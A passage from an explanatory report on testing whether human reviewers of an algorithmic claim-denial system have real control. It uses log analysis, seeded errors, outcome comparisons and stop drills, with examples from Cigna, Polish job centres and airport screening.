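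The auditor can also ask reviewers privately whether they feel they have a choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. If a team talks about its decisions this way, it may have noticed a problem that the auditor missed. But reviewers can also feel they have control when they don't. For example, a reviewer who clicks "release" at 17:50 probably feels that she has stopped the letter.

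### Reading the logs

The auditor collects a few months of records showing, for each claim, when the reviewer opened it, whether they opened the notes, what they decided and when, and whether a letter went out. She then compares the records across reviewers, hospitals and times of day.

Useful measures include the share of denials for which someone opened the notes, the share of decisions made faster than a person could read the claim, and the share of releases that stopped a letter from going out.

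If reviewers never opened the notes on most of the claims they denied, the insurer can't say that they reviewed those claims. But opening the notes doesn't prove that a reviewer read them, even if 12 minutes passed before the denial, because the reviewer could have spent that time on something else.

The override rate is the easiest figure to get from the logs, but it is one of the worst to rely on. Suppose 1,200 claims are flagged in a day and 120 of those flags are wrong. A team that releases 120 of the flagged claims at random has an override rate of 10%, the same as the share of flags that are wrong, but it catches only about 12 of the 120 errors. On about 95% of days, it would catch between 6 and 18.

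The eight careful reviewers in version A read 240 claims and release the 24 that the model flagged wrongly. They override 2% of all flags, a fifth of the random team's rate, but catch twice as many errors.

### Few changes to Polish profiles

A very low override rate can still be informative. In 2014, for example, Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system, wrote for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

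The mistakes that clerks corrected can't outnumber all the changes they made, so

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

We can't conclude from the override rate that the clerks were rubber-stamping unless we also estimate how often the software was wrong. If it gave 10% of people the wrong profile, the clerks caught at most a tenth of those mistakes, but if it was wrong for only 1%, they could have caught nearly all of them.

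Niklas gave other reasons to doubt that the clerks had real authority. They had little time to consider each profile, feared how their supervisors would react, and believed the process was objective. A permissions check could have found the first two problems. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling, and the government later decided to scrap it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

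Cigna's records are a stronger example because they include time as well as decisions. ProPublica reported an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which isn't long enough to open a patient's file. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that rate. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases, and a permissions check should cover incentives of this kind.

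Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but defended the system by saying that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. On this view, people made the decision when they wrote the list of tests that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis.

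The real authority seems to have belonged to whoever decided what went on the list. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage. They estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. An auditor who studied only the doctors' signatures would have missed the decision that settled those claims in advance.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, they say that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge rejected some of the legal claims because the plaintiffs had brought them too late. He also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that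 this system had denied their treatment. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

By August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed a schedule, subject to the judge's approval, that would give them until March 2027 to submit their arguments on whether the case can go ahead as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Journalists obtained the 1.2-second figure from company documents, and no court has yet made a finding on it.

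### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a case known to be wrong that a tester places in the review queue to measure how often reviewers catch such errors. Seeding errors is close to a direct test of tracking, because the tester changes the facts and sees whether the outcome changes too.

The insurer takes 60 old claims that it wrongly denied, such as ones that patients later won on appeal. It changes the names and dates, restores the model's original flag and mixes the claims into the review queue, three a day for 20 working days. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the planted claims. Any letters about them go to an address inside the company, so no patient gets a false denial. The insurer should also plant some claims that it was right to deny, because a team could catch every planted error by approving every claim.

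**Measure.** Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60, which is 75%. With only 60 cases, luck matters, so the insurer should report a range. A common method, the Wilson interval, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the true catch rate is plausibly anywhere from about 63% to 84%. To narrow that to about five points either side, the insurer would need nearly 300 seeded errors.

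The results are even less precise for individual reviewers. If each reviewer gets seven or eight of the errors, one who catches six of eight has a catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 93%. The insurer shouldn't use these individual rates to decide who gets a bonus.

The team fails if it misses more errors than the insurer can justify. The insurer can also spoil the test by planting the errors in the wrong place. Putting all 60 on the reviewers' desks as claims they must read measures how well they read. To measure the whole process, the insurer can mix the errors with the 1,200 daily flags before anyone chooses what to review. Reviewers who read a random fifth of the flags would open about 12 of the 60. If they caught 75% of those, they would find nine, so the process would catch 15% of the planted errors.

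Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An insurer could advertise that its reviewers catch 75% of errors and still send 102 of the 120 wrong denials every day. To find out what happens to patients, an auditor has to plant the errors before the review queue.

### The precedent at airports

For many years, airports have used software called threat image projection to insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if she reported it, or that she missed it if she didn't. This gives the airport a record of her performance and gives her practice at spotting things she might otherwise rarely see.

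The insurer could copy the immediate feedback. A reviewer who learns the same day that she missed a mistyped billing code may look for one the next day, but she may never hear about a successful appeal. The insurer would also need a large stock of cases, because reviewers could learn to recognise them if there were only a few.

Projected images test only whether a screener recognises a threat on a screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back, a failure that no X-ray image could have revealed. The insurer's seeded errors have the same limit if the tester records only the reviewer's click and doesn't check whether the letter went out.

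### Comparing outcomes with and without the reviewer

Catching errors is only worthwhile if the reviewer doesn't create too many new ones. An outcome comparison counts both.

In version A, the reviewers can read only 240 of the 1,200 flagged claims, so the insurer can choose those 240 by lottery without taking a review away from anyone. An independent panel then reads those 240 claims and another 240 that nobody reviewed. The panel shouldn't know which group a claim came from, what the model recommended or what the reviewer decided. If the panel finds a wrong denial, the insurer pays the patient.

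At 12 minutes a claim, the panel would spend 5,760 minutes on the 480 claims, or two days' work for the whole review team. Using appeals instead would take less work but be much less reliable, because so few patients appeal.

Suppose the panel finds 24 wrong denials in the unreviewed group and six in the reviewed group. The reviewers have cut wrong denials from 10% to 2.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3 to 12). The panel must also count the claims the reviewers released that the insurer didn't owe.

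The reviewers fail the test if the two groups look the same, or if their own mistakes do more harm than the ones they prevent. Without any reviewers, the insurer makes 120 mistakes a day on flagged claims, all of them wrong denials. With the team that releases 120 claims at random, it would make 108 wrong denials and 108 wrong payments, a total of 216 mistakes. That is arguably worse than having no reviewers, unless a wrong denial is at least nine times as bad as a wrong payment.

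To test for synergy, the insurer could add a third group of claims that reviewers read without seeing the flag. If reviewers make fewer mistakes on these claims, the flag is misleading them, as the wrong advice misled doctors in the heart-sound experiment.

Some claims have no clear right answer. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a patient needed a second scan. Kozlovski argues that the reasons for and against an action don't always single out one best choice, and that this complicates tracking. The insurer should therefore have two people read each claim and report their disagreements separately. It should plant errors only in claims on which experts agree, though this makes the planted cases easier than some real ones.

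### A live stop drill

A reviewer may judge single claims well and still be unable to stop a fault that affects hundreds of them. The insurer can test whether she can by asking her to stop the letters on an ordinary working day.

The tester adds a few dummy claims to the batch, with their letters addressed to the insurer's own office. Without warning, she asks the reviewer on duty to stop the day's denials. She repeats this on other days at different times, including just before and just after 17:30. A manager who knows about the drill stands by to restart the process, because delayed answers also harm patients.

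In another version, the tester plants a group of wrong flags from one hospital without giving any instruction, then waits to see whether anyone notices the pattern and asks for a stop. This is harder because someone has to recognise the problem and be willing to interrupt everyone's work. Chiodo and colleagues list a lack of courage among the human causes of failure, and consider it a particular risk when a person can only let the process continue or halt it.

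The tester records the time from the instruction, or from the first visible sign, until the last letter leaves. She also counts the dummy letters that go out after the command, and should do this by counting envelopes rather than relying on the status on the screen. Chiodo and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove a human role isn't a façade, because a machine could ignore the person's answers or even reverse them.

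The insurer fails the test if letters still go out after the reviewer orders a stop, if the only person who can authorise the stop has gone home, or if the reviewer doesn't know whom to call. In version A, a drill at 17:35 would fail because the scheduler has already made its list. The insurer also fails if a manager later reprimands a reviewer who stopped the letters for a good reason that turned out to be wrong, because her colleagues would learn not to stop letters themselves.

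A successful drill shows only that the command worked that day. The insurer should repeat the drill after every change to the model, the scheduler or the staff rota.

### When testing changes how people behave

Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual. If an insurer announces that it will plant errors during one week each year, it will learn only how well people review during that week. Planting a few errors every day greatly reduces this problem, because any extra care becomes part of ordinary work. Airports, for example, want their screeners to expect a fake gun at any moment.

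Rewarding reviewers for each seeded error they catch creates a more serious problem, because they may release doubtful claims just in case or spend their time looking for signs that a claim is planted. It is better to tell reviewers that tests happen, give them feedback, and judge the team's working conditions before judging individuals. Secret tests used mainly for discipline could also damage what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions" by teaching reviewers to protect themselves instead of the patient.

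### When planted cases aren't like real ones

The insurer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. Old claims that patients won on appeal would have been little help in predicting how the vendor's next update would misread a billing code, so a team could catch 75% of the planted errors and almost none of the new ones.

Planting errors also makes them more common, and people find common things more easily. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Three extra errors a day make little difference to the insurer, which already has 120, but they would make a large difference to someone who approves a coding agent's actions and might otherwise see one dangerous command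 a month. Anthropic's vendor limited this effect by planting only one dangerous command per session, but even that may be far more than a user normally sees.

The best check is to compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors with how often they catch the real errors found by the independent panel. If they catch 75% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the seeded errors are too easy, and the insurer should use the lower figure. It can then use the real errors that reviewers missed as the next set of seeded errors.

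### Choosing a pass mark

No standard sets a minimum acceptable catch rate. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call the question of how much is enough "open and important", but leave it to others. The legal definitions of human involvement don't give a number either. An insurer could therefore run every test, get poor results and declare them good enough.

A reviewer who can't change the outcome has no real authority, and a stop button that doesn't work isn't a safeguard, so neither failure needs a pass mark. For everything else, the insurer can base the pass mark on how much harm it will tolerate. Suppose it decides, after consulting people who represent patients, to tolerate no more than 30 wrong denials a day. If 120 flags a day are wrong, its review process must catch at least 90 of them, or 75%.

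Catching 45 out of 60 wouldn't prove that the reviewers' true rate is at least 75%, because it could be as low as 63%. They would have to catch 52 for the bottom of the 95% confidence interval to reach 75%. The insurer should choose the pass mark before the test, because afterwards managers will be tempted to pick one that the team has already met.

The insurer's eight reviewers can read only a fifth of the flagged claims, so the insurer would fail its own test every month until its managers hired more reviewers, flagged fewer claims or found a better way to choose which ones to read.
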